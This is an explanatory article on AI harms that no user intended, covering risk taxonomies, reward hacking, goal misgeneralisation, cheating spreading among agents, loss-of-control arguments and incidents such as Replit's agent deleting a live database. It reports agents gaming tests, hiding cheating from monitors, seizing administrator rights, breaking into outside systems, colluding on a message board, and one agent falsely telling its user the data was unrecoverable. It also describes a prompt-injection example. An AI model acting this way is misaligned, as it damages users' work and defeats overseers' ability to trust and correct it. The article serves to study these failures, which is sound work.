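# AI Harm Without a Malicious User, and Why Public Debate Emphasises Misuse

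## What is the difference between misuse and failure without a malicious user?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can contribute to harm whether or not anyone intends it. A fraudster may train a speech model on recordings of a woman's voice, then use that voice to phone her father and ask for money. The model works as the fraudster wishes, and the fraudster intends the father to lose his savings. By contrast, a programmer may ask a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software) to fix a fault in a program, and the agent may delete the programmer's database in the process, as Replit's agent did to a customer's live data in July 2025. Nobody, including the person who gave the instructions, wanted the data deleted.

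Researchers and governments generally call the fraud misuse or malicious use, but they have no settled name for the deletion. Writers variously call it an accident, a mistake, a malfunction or a case of misalignment, and these terms differ enough in meaning that two people could count the same events and get different totals.

### The main terms

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or browsing the web, over many steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, unreliable behaviour is more dangerous in agents because an agent may take a bad step before anyone looks, whereas a person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer.

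Misuse is when a person uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose. Autonomous failure is when an AI system causes harm that no one involved wanted, through either error or misalignment. In an error, the system fails at its intended task, for example by giving false information or misreading a road. In misalignment, the system competently pursues a goal that its makers and users did not intend.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from future, highly general AI, gives an imagined example of misalignment. A code-writing system is rewarded in training according to how many of its proposed changes go into service. It becomes very skilled at getting changes accepted, which is not quite the same as writing good code. So it supplies mediocre tests that its own work passes easily, and it takes shortcuts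 where the human reviewers are unlikely to notice.

Structural harm comes from competition or the wider setting, even though no one misuses the system and it works as designed. This idea entered the discussion later than the others, as a criticism of them.

### How the classes developed

By 2019 most people who wrote about AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) described misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives, and accidents as AI systems behaving in unintended ways. The standard example of an accident was a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. Policy then focuses on that step, by keeping the technology from malicious people or making engineers more careful, and neglects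 whatever made the step likely.

They illustrated the gap with the railways of Europe before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. But if the interpretation is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though they ran as intended and no one misused them. AI might similarly undermine nuclear deterrence. If better data analysis let one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, both would have reason to escalate early in a crisis, and a war could follow in which no AI system took part.

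Zwetsloot and Dafoe call such a risk structural because it would stay much the same if any one person behaved differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where the steepness of the slope may matter more than whatever set the snow moving.

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Whittlestone and a co-author treat structure as a way of looking at any risk, and advise against making it a third category beside misuse and accident. For example, a developer who skimps on safety because rivals do so creates an accident risk with a structural cause. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is structural, although one can still ask how far incentives contributed to a particular harm.

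Google DeepMind's 2025 scheme, which Dafoe also worked on, has four classes: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It keeps the earlier structural class but splits accidents into misalignment, where the AI system "knowingly" causes harm that its developer did not intend, and mistakes, where the system did not "know" that the harm would follow.

Shah and colleagues use "know" in an unusually wide sense. They count an output as misaligned if it causes harm for an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is one present in the system itself or in its training. The system need not be able to state the reason, as long as researchers could in principle detect it inside the model. An extrinsic reason lies in the system's surroundings. For example, a system makes a mistake if it tells a normally funny joke about death because nobody mentioned that the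 user is at a funeral. An agent that runs a power grid also makes a mistake if it overloads a line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance.

DeepMind's definition of misalignment therefore covers many cases. It includes a lending model that rejects too many applicants from a minority group, because the bias is in the model itself. Under the narrower definition given above, the competent pursuit of an unintended aim, many people would call the same model faulty rather than misaligned, because it was meant to judge who will repay and does so badly. Anyone comparing figures for "misalignment" has to check which definition they are based on.

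The four areas overlap and do not cover everything, and Shah and colleagues do not present them as a strict classification. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company's computers, which would be both misuse and misalignment.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and its 2026 successor use three classes instead. In the 2026 edition, malicious use includes crime with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include both ordinary reliability problems, such as fabricated information and flawed code, and the most extreme form of misalignment, loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks follow from the widespread deployment of capable AI, such as disruption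 of the labour market and threats to human autonomy.

The word "systemic" can mislead, because the European Union's AI Act uses it for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. The risk that a terrorist builds a chemical weapon with a model's help falls under malicious use in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it could well be a systemic risk under the Act.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) summarises a Chinese framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that divides risks into misuse, loss of control, accident and systemic risks. Misuse is the category that varies least between frameworks, though DeepMind's version excludes harm that the developer itself intends. Almost every framework divides the remaining risks differently.

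### What the MIT catalogue counts

The repository itself, maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, instead classifies risks by their causes. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 descriptions of risk from 74 existing documents. They tried to classify each by whose decision or action causes the risk, whether the outcome is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, and whether the risk arises before or after the system goes into use. They could do this for 1,480 of the descriptions, or 86%. They adapted the scheme from Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 classification of dangerous AI by timing and cause.

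| Question | Answer | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Which entity causes the risk? | A human | 38% |
| | An AI system | 42% |
| | Both in interaction, or unclear | 21% |
| Is the outcome intentional? | Intentional (expected) | 35% |
| | Unintentional (unexpected) | 35% |
| | Not clearly specified | about 30% (the remainder) |
| When does the risk arise? | Before deployment | 13% |
| | After deployment | 62% |
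| | Both, or unspecified | 25% |

Overall, the documents do not describe deliberate harm more often than accidental harm, but the percentages do not measure how often either kind happens. Each description counts once, whether it concerns a pandemic or a plagiarised essay, and Slattery and colleagues did not record likelihood or severity. A single reviewer coded each risk, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would code them the same way.

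The table also doesn't show the share of autonomous failures. Of the risks, 42% come from an AI system and 35% are unintentional, but the overlap could be anything from zero to 35%. Another difficulty is that the scheme applies the word "intentional" to AI systems as well as to people. An AI system that deceives its overseers in pursuit of its own aim would most naturally count as "AI, intentional", which gives it the same label for intent as a human fraudster but a different label for who acted. An AI system's error fits best under "AI, unintentional". A careless user or a negligent engineer goes under "human, unintentional", a combination that the older division into misuse and accident tended to hide.

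The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of real events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, now uses the same scheme to label its entries.

### A two-question test

Whether a single event is misuse or a failure without a malicious user depends mostly on whether any person wanted the harm and whether the system did what its user asked.

| Case | Did any person want the harm? | Did the system do what its user asked? | Result |
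|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster clones a voice to get money | Yes, the user | Yes | Misuse |
| A coding agent wipes a database during a repair | No | No | Autonomous failure |
| An outsider plants instructions that an honest user's agent follows | Yes, the outsider | No | Misuse by the outsider, through a weakness in the system |
| A careless user orders the deletion of a folder that holds the only copy of some records | No | Yes | Human carelessness |
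| A company knowingly ships a faulty product, which then fails | No, though the company knew of the danger | No | Autonomous failure, with a human decision behind it |

If the answer to both questions is "no", the agent failed, but we don't yet know how. It made an error if it confused the live database with a test copy, but it was misaligned if it deleted the records because an empty database was the quickest way to make a failing check pass. The damage looks the same in both cases, so somebody has to use the agent's logs or the model itself to reconstruct why it acted.

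In a prompt injection, an outsider places text where an AI system will read it, and the system obeys the text as if it came from the user. Suppose an agent sorts a woman's e-mail, and one message orders it to forward her bank letters to a stranger, which it does. The case is misuse because the sender intended the theft, although the system was the woman's and her own instructions were harmless. DeepMind's definition of misuse fits the case awkwardly because it refers to a user who instructs the system to cause harm. Shah and colleagues also quote an older and wider definition, by Miles Brundage and others in 2018, which includes anyone who compromises an AI system in order to attack someone. The agent also failed, because a competent human secretary would not take orders from a stranger's letter. Slattery and colleagues classify attacks on AI systems under privacy and security, separately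 from malicious actors. The same theft could therefore be counted as misuse in one tally, as a system failure in another, and under privacy and security in a third.

Cases involving a careless user are hard to classify when it is unclear what the user asked for. A man who names a folder and orders its deletion gets what he asked for. If he only tells the agent to tidy up the project, and it deletes the only copy of his customer records, his words perhaps allow the deletion, but he plainly did not want it. The more an instruction leaves open, the more the outcome depends on the system's own choices, and the closer the case is to autonomous failure. Agents exist largely to take loose instructions, so many cases will fall near the border between careless use and autonomous failure.

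A well-known real counterpart to the company that ships a faulty product is Uber, whose self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. No one wanted a death, so this was not misuse. The last step was an error, because the car failed to avoid a person in the road, but calling the crash an error leaves out the most important decision, which was to switch off the brake.

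A comment beneath Whittlestone's piece borrows five grades from law: intent; oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect; recklessness, where the person knows there is a chance of harm; negligence, where the person should have known; and accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know. Under the first question of the test, every grade except intent gets the answer "no". Some critics complain that calling all four of these "accident" excuses developers. The test only classifies how a harm came about, and blame has to be settled separately.

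### Grace's objection

In *Misalignment and misuse*, a post on the blog of the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2020) doubts that sorting disasters into misuse, misalignment and accident helps with the ones most worth worrying about. Grace defines misuse as a bad outcome that the people involved wanted, misalignment as one that the AI wanted but its creators did not, and accident as one that happened through error although those in power did not want it. Grace then describes a case that is hard to fit into any of the three categories.

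Suppose Bob runs a struggling business and can buy an AI system that plans business strategy and would make him thrive. He suspects that if everyone does the same, AI systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys it anyway, much as firms buy petrol vehicles even when their owners expect a climate catastrophe. The systems prove profitable and gain resources and influence. Their actual goal is for certain businesses to nominally succeed, and they eventually use everything in the universe to create many flourishing twenty-first-century companies, in a future that is worth nothing to anyone else.

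Bob's choice sounds like misuse because he made it knowingly, but the result also sounds like misalignment because the machines' own values won out. The legislators and manufacturers who let the decision fall to Bob may have done so by accident. Grace concludes that outcomes come from combinations of choices, and that it can be a mistake to trace them to one party's values. The disaster required both Bob's indifference and the system's strange aims, a combination Grace regards as a natural route to ruin in a market economy.

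Part of the puzzle comes from the word "wanted". Bob wants a thriving business and merely accepts the ruined future, so on a strict reading he is not a misuser, and the lawyers' scale would put him at or near recklessness. In the two-question test, the answers are "no" and, at least for Bob's lifetime, "yes", which puts him next to the careless user. Structural harm is the closest label, but it assumes a system that works as designed, and no designer asked for a universe of nominal companies. So Grace is right that the case doesn't fit any single class. The example is remote, but any product that pleases its buyer and harms strangers raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Her objection applies most strongly to attempts to divide disasters into a percentage from misuse and a percentage from misalignment, as if each disaster had one cause.

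### What the distinction is good for

The classes are useful for choosing countermeasures, which is why Shah and colleagues drew them. Against misuse, they propose training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for users who seek dangerous capabilities, limiting those capabilities to vetted customers, and protecting model weights from theft. None of these measures would have saved the programmer's database, because no filter should refuse a request to repair a program, and a vetting process would admit the programmer.

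For misalignment, Shah and colleagues propose better human oversight during training, with AI systems helping the overseers, and a second line of defence in case training fails. The second line treats the AI system as an untrusted insider, limiting its permissions and monitoring what it does. Their defences against misuse also include monitoring, but there the suspect is the user rather than the model. For mistakes, they rely mostly on ordinary safety engineering, such as release in stages and "shields" that check each action before it takes effect. They judge severe harm, meaning harm on the scale of humanity, much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment, so they leave mistakes out of their plan, though mistakes can still cause smaller harms such as the loss of a database. They also leave out structural risks, which often call for norms and institutions that one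 developer cannot supply.

The remedies can also conflict. A system that follows its user's wishes more faithfully is safer when the programmer uses it but more dangerous when the fraudster does. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that aligning future, generally intelligent AI agents need not increase the risk of misuse in principle, but that many current alignment techniques and their foreseeable improvements plausibly do. To limit that risk, they recommend robustness methods, AI control methods, and especially good governance. If they are right, a developer who tracks only one of the two dangers could make the other worse without noticing.

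## How can an AI system do harm that nobody wanted?

Harm that nobody wanted can come from error or from misalignment. Ordinary error needs little explanation. Most of the other mechanisms begin in training, especially reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or a simple program that runs tests.

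### Errors that nobody catches

AI agents often fail for ordinary reasons. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, draw on aviation safety to sort these reasons into three groups. The first is flaws in the system itself, such as bad training data or faulty code between the model and its tools. The second is problems with the task or its surroundings, such as a vague request or a broken tool. The third is the agent's errors in observing, understanding or deciding, such as misreading what its user meant.

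One example is a customer-service agent that normally looks up a shopper's past orders but gives generic advice when the order system limits how many requests it will answer. In 2024 the researcher Buck Shlegeris described a real case in which an agent with remote access to a computer made changes that left the machine unusable. Causes can also combine. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users excessively. OpenAI concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have caused the problem together.

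Many errors do harm only when a person acts on them or lets them pass, so the danger depends on the person checking as well as the system. Suppose an assistant makes a mistake in 1% of invoices and a clerk catches 95% of the mistakes. Five wrong payments get through in every 10,000. The assistant's maker then cuts the error rate to 0.2%. After months of nearly flawless invoices, the clerk only glances at them and catches half the mistakes. Ten wrong payments now get through in every 10,000, twice as many as before, even though the assistant makes one-fifth as many mistakes.

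Those numbers are invented, but accident researchers know the pattern from other industries. Williams and Yampolskiy's *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes how organisations drift towards the limits of acceptable practice because a good safety record makes people complacent.

### Goals that leave something out

A system can also do exactly what its designers specified and still go wrong, because they specified the wrong thing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects about 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over, which raised its bottom face and was easier than picking the block up and placing it on the blue one.

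The best-known example comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that learned to play for the highest score. Human players understand that the aim is to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it circled repeatedly, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

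A fuller specification helps, but designers can easily leave something out. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the designers of the Lego task would also have to require that the red block's top face is above its bottom face and that the two blocks line up. People judging the result can also make mistakes. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the person scoring it thought it had succeeded.

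Better learning algorithms make the problem worse in one respect, because a weak algorithm might never find an intricate loophole and instead learn something closer to what the designers meant. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that accurate specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

### Why training strengthens a shortcut

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent exploits a gap between the score and the task. The boat is an early case. There are many more among today's coding agents, because developers train them largely on software tasks that a program can grade. If the tests pass, the attempt earns the reward. An agent can make the tests pass by fixing the software, but also by looking for a published copy of the fix, or by writing code that detects the test and returns the expected answer.

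Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a hard task in a much simplified form of reinforcement learning. At first it takes a shortcut in only 2% of attempts and works honestly in the rest. The shortcut passes the tests 60% of the time, while honest work passes 5% of the time. Training then shifts the model's behaviour to match the mix of attempts that earned a reward.

| Round | Shortcuts tried | Shortcuts rewarded | Honest attempts | Honest attempts rewarded | Shortcuts as a share of rewarded attempts | Overall pass rate |
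|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 980 | 49 | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | 197 | 118 | 803 | 40 | 75% | 16% |
| 3 | 746 | 448 | 254 | 13 | 97% | 46% |

Each round multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 12 (60% divided by 5%). By the fourth round the model takes the shortcut in 97% of attempts, though nobody asked it to. A developer who watches only the pass rate sees it climb from 6% to 46% and may conclude that the model is learning to program.

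Real training takes smaller steps but pushes in the same direction. If *p* is the share of attempts that use the shortcut, the average reward is 0.60*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), or 0.05 + 0.55*p*, which grows with *p*. Under a common method called policy gradient, the push towards the shortcut is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) × 0.55, where 0.55 is the difference between the two success rates. When *p* is zero there is no push, so training cannot strengthen a shortcut that the model never tries. Because the push also depends on the difference in success rates, training favours shortcuts most on hard tasks, where honest work rarely succeeds. If honest work succeeded in 70% of attempts, the difference would be negative and training would drive the shortcut out.

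Developers can discourage cheating by penalising it, but they can penalise only what they catch. Suppose a pass scores 1, a failure 0 and a caught shortcut −1, and the checks catch a fraction *c* of shortcuts, whether or not the shortcuts worked. The average shortcut then scores 0.60(1 − *c*) − *c*, which stays above the honest average of 0.05 until *c* reaches about 34%. If a caught shortcut scores 0 instead, the checks have to catch nearly 92% before honest attempts score higher on average.

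Stricter checks can also teach a model to disguise its cheating. If the checks catch half of all crude shortcuts, those shortcuts average a score of −0.20, and training suppresses them. But the model may occasionally produce a disguised shortcut, and the checks may catch only 5% of those. Disguised shortcuts average 0.52, about ten times the honest score, so training reinforces both the cheating and the disguise. The developers then catch fewer cheats and may believe they have solved the problem.

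*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) summarises a similar result from a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who made the reward depend partly on a monitor that read the agents' written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intent.

### Reward hacking in current models

OpenAI found the same process in its own training runs when it investigated a July 2026 break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own. The agent exploited a security flaw in this setup to reach the original, then copied it into its answer. The copy earned the reward, so training reinforced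 the behaviour. OpenAI also found that such cheating became more common during the training runs.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether coding models look for a leaked answer even when none is available. Gui ran each model three times on 20 difficult tasks from three large open-source projects, including Linux. The models had no internet access, and Gui had removed all later versions of the code from the projects' histories. Nearly every model searched anyway. Typically, a model began with honest work, got stuck, and then searched the project's history, the raw storage beneath it, and finally the rest of the disk. The attempts clustered on the hardest tasks, as we would expect from the worked example. Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that did leak the answers. This is plausible, but Gui observed finished models, not their training.

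*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. The seven agents it tested took the shortcuts at rates from 20.8% (the Chinese model Kimi K2.5) to 76.1% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6). A prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the rate by only about six percentage points.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined its own cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find a hidden string by hacking within set limits. AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model tried to cheat in some runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models about the cheating afterwards, they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

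None of these percentages show how often an AI office assistant cheats, because Gui chose hard tasks and *BAITBENCH* used tasks that tempt models to cheat. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and infers that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal.

### The wrong goal from the right score

A system can learn the wrong goal even when training rewards the right thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles expertly, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

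In training, "reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every level, so the score did not distinguish between them, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its designers intended. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because an agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to cause very bad outcomes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a better internal model of the world should reduce incompetent failures, but could also let an agent plan more effectively towards the wrong goal.

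The failure in CoinRun was easy to fix. Goal generalisation improved greatly when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same original failure, and found that the agent could find a coin anywhere after training with coins scattered across the rightmost fifth of the level. But a designer has to suspect which two things the training has confused before varying one of them, which is much harder with a general-purpose assistant than with a coin and a wall.

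Developers usually train such an assistant in several stages, and a goal learned in an early stage may persist after a later one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small agents to seek objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Most of the agents learned to seek one object and then another. They then offered each agent pairs of objects, including some with colours or shapes it had never seen. The agents chose consistently enough that a simple ranking predicted about 90% of their choices. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked.

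Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for a related confusion in OpenAI's o3, one of the most capable models of its time. In training, doing what the developers want and doing what the grader rewards usually coincide, so a model might learn to do either. The researchers took versions of o3 from successive points in a training run, without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which graders reward one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If a model follows the grader, its two copies should write code in different styles.

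The preference for the grader tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones, while preferences between other authorities changed much less. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed for the task. The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on which conduct the documents described graders as rewarding. These were unfinished models, not products, but the result suggests another reason why penalties may work less well than hoped. As Højmark and colleagues note, a model that follows the grader can look identical to a well-aligned one while the grader is watching.

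### Access and resources as useful means

Some intermediate aims help with almost any final aim. Information, money and access to other computers are useful whether an agent is booking flights or breaking codes, and an agent that has been switched off can do neither. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. It requires only that an AI system can work out what would help, not that it craves power. Citing theoretical work by Omohundro (2008) and by Turner and colleagues (2021), Langosco and colleagues warn that a system that competently pursues a misaligned goal may therefore seek power and deceive its operators.

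Langosco and colleagues also produced a very small, related example in a maze game with keys and chests. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained it where keys were scarce. When they made keys plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless.

A case from OpenAI's training runs is closer to what the theorists had in mind. OpenAI instructed an agent to publish a post on a test social media site with a last-updated time of noon on 22 April 2025. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, discovered that its browser ran with administrator rights, used them to take full control of the machine and changed the time. This earned a reward, which may have made similar behaviour more likely later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and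 the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents went further. They stopped reasoning about their own tasks and gathered access, credentials and information that might be useful to a whole group of agents.

The agents may have behaved this way because they worked out that access is useful, as the theory predicts, or because training rewarded exploring so often that it became a habit. The evidence does not yet distinguish between these explanations. If the behaviour is a habit, it might fade in unfamiliar surroundings, but an agent that plans to gain access could find new ways to do so there. These cases also do not show an AI system accumulating resources for months in pursuit of a lasting goal, which is the behaviour that worries the theorists most.

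### Bad habits that spread between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's output, so one agent's misconduct can influence the rest. Vaid studied this in 17 experiments on six frontier models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that their design and analysis were fixed beforehand. They involved 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as one agent and counting it again in each round of a longer experiment.

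Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Vaid's instructions forbade agents from tampering with tests or writing code for particular test inputs, so an agent could pass the faulty test only by breaking a rule. It could instead submit correct code and fail, or write "ABORT" and report the problem.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
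|---|---|
| Nothing; it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, in the same conversation | 70% |
| No teammates' work on an earlier problem, in the same conversation | 32% |

These rates all come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which supplied about 80% of the agents. The effect varied between models. A single accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu et al., 2026), which Vaid cites, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more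 often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

An accepted cheat gives other agents a working method and a sign that cheating is tolerated. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When one added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the apparent permission mattered. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, which suggests that the method alone was often enough. Permission could also prompt cheating without an example. After reading that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated.

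Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Cheating occurred in 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share to 12%. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

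Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Outside such experiments, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board in July 2026 to help one another cheat, according to Greenblatt (2026).

### The arithmetic of scale

Even a very rare failure will happen often if people use a system enough. If one run in 100,000 fails, a billion runs a day produce 10,000 failures a day, or about 3.65 million a year. Both inputs are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out how severe the failures are, whether anyone detects them, and whether they tend to occur together.

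Suppose AI systems make 10,000 errors a day, ranging from a misspelt name to a wiped hospital database. If one in 1,000 does serious damage, there are ten serious failures a day. Checks that catch 99% of all errors would let 100 through each day, but if the checkers grew complacent and caught only 90%, 1,000 would get through.

Failures are correlated when they tend to happen together. If they are independent, the daily count will almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300, and a company can plan for that. But copies of the same model share the same faults, so many can fail at once. A flaw could do nothing for 999 days, then make 10 million runs fail on the thousandth, when some widely used piece of software changes. The average would still be 10,000 a day, but hospitals and banks that could handle 10,000 scattered failures might not cope with 10 million at once. Failures can also cluster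 when they spread from one agent to another, as in Vaid's networks.

Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, which Williams and Yampolskiy apply to AI, leads to a similar conclusion without the numbers. It holds that any system whose parts interact in complex ways and depend tightly on one another will eventually have an accident that its operators cannot follow as it unfolds. Critics reply that such an accident may not happen while the system is still in use. That reply is weaker for AI agents, because a billion runs a day add up to a great deal of use in a short time.

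### The argument for catastrophe

Some researchers think these mechanisms could lead people to lose control of advanced AI systems permanently. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers train AI systems on scores that only approximate what they want. (Observed.)
2. Training strengthens behaviour that scores well, including cheating, and penalties do not reliably remove it. (Observed in experiments; developers have also seen their own training runs reinforce cheating.)
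3. Some systems therefore acquire goals that their developers did not intend, and pursue them competently in new conditions. (Observed in simple games. The evidence from frontier models, such as the o3 experiment, is partial.)
4. Such systems seek access and resources and resist correction, because these help with most goals. (Observed for access during a task. Lasting accumulation of resources and determined resistance are forecasts.)
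5. Future systems will be able to defeat the people and safeguards that restrain them. (Observed for particular safeguards; a forecast for society's defences as a whole.)
6. Developers will deploy such systems widely before they can reliably prevent the behaviour in premises 2 to 4. (Forecast.)
7. People will then lose control and be unable to regain it, with catastrophic results. (Forecast, and the conclusion of the argument.)

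Much of the disagreement is about the step from the second premise to the third and fourth. A model that cheats on coding tests may have only a set of bad habits, and no goal that it would pursue consistently over a long plan. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always skips difficult tests without reasoning about the reward. They still expect models to pursue reward more as developers do more reinforcement learning. Anyone who sees AI as only a tool will probably stop at the third premise.

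The sixth premise can be challenged because some remedies work. In preliminary experiments after the July incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software of its coding product could cut its models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the original level. Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments also suggests that a capable model does not necessarily copy cheats. However, OpenAI had not applied its product safeguards to the tests in which the incident began, which shows that developers may not use an existing remedy everywhere they need it. AISI adds that more capable models may cheat in more damaging and less detectable ways, even if they cheat no more often.

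The conclusion requires all of the premises, so modest disagreements about each one produce large differences in the conclusion's probability. Someone who accepts the first two and gives each of the next four a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, arrives at about 6%. Someone who gives each of those four an 80% chance arrives at about 41%.

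## What happened in the incidents of 2025 and 2026?

The best-known AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 did limited damage, such as a deleted database that its owner recovered, stolen passwords, and a small website full of machine-written messages. No incident in those years came near the permanent loss of control that some researchers fear. Nobody involved wanted the damage that did occur, and the records are often detailed enough to compare a system's instructions with what it did.

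### A coding agent deletes a live database

Replit is a company whose AI agent builds software from instructions in ordinary English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a network for people in the business-software industry, used the agent to build an application and described his progress on social media. By the ninth day he had declared a "code freeze", an instruction to change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

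Lemkin soon noticed the deletion because he was working with the agent at the time. When he asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked" at some empty results and that he could not recover the data. He tried anyway and got it back, so the lasting harm was mostly lost time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Replit then began to separate each customer's live database from the copy the agent works on, and promised a mode for discussing plans with the agent without it changing code.

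The agent's claim that it panicked is weak evidence about the cause. A language model asked to explain its behaviour writes a plausible explanation, which may not match the process that produced the behaviour. So we still don't know whether the deletion was an error or misalignment. The agent's claim that the data was gone was false, and it could have done more damage than the deletion, because Lemkin might have believed it and given up on recovering the data. Replit's main remedy, blocking the agent's access to the live database, should help whatever the cause.

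### Advice that put a man in hospital

An AI system can also do harm without any tools. In 2025 three doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet after reading about the ill effects of table salt (sodium chloride). After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Bromide, once a common sedative, is poisonous in large amounts.

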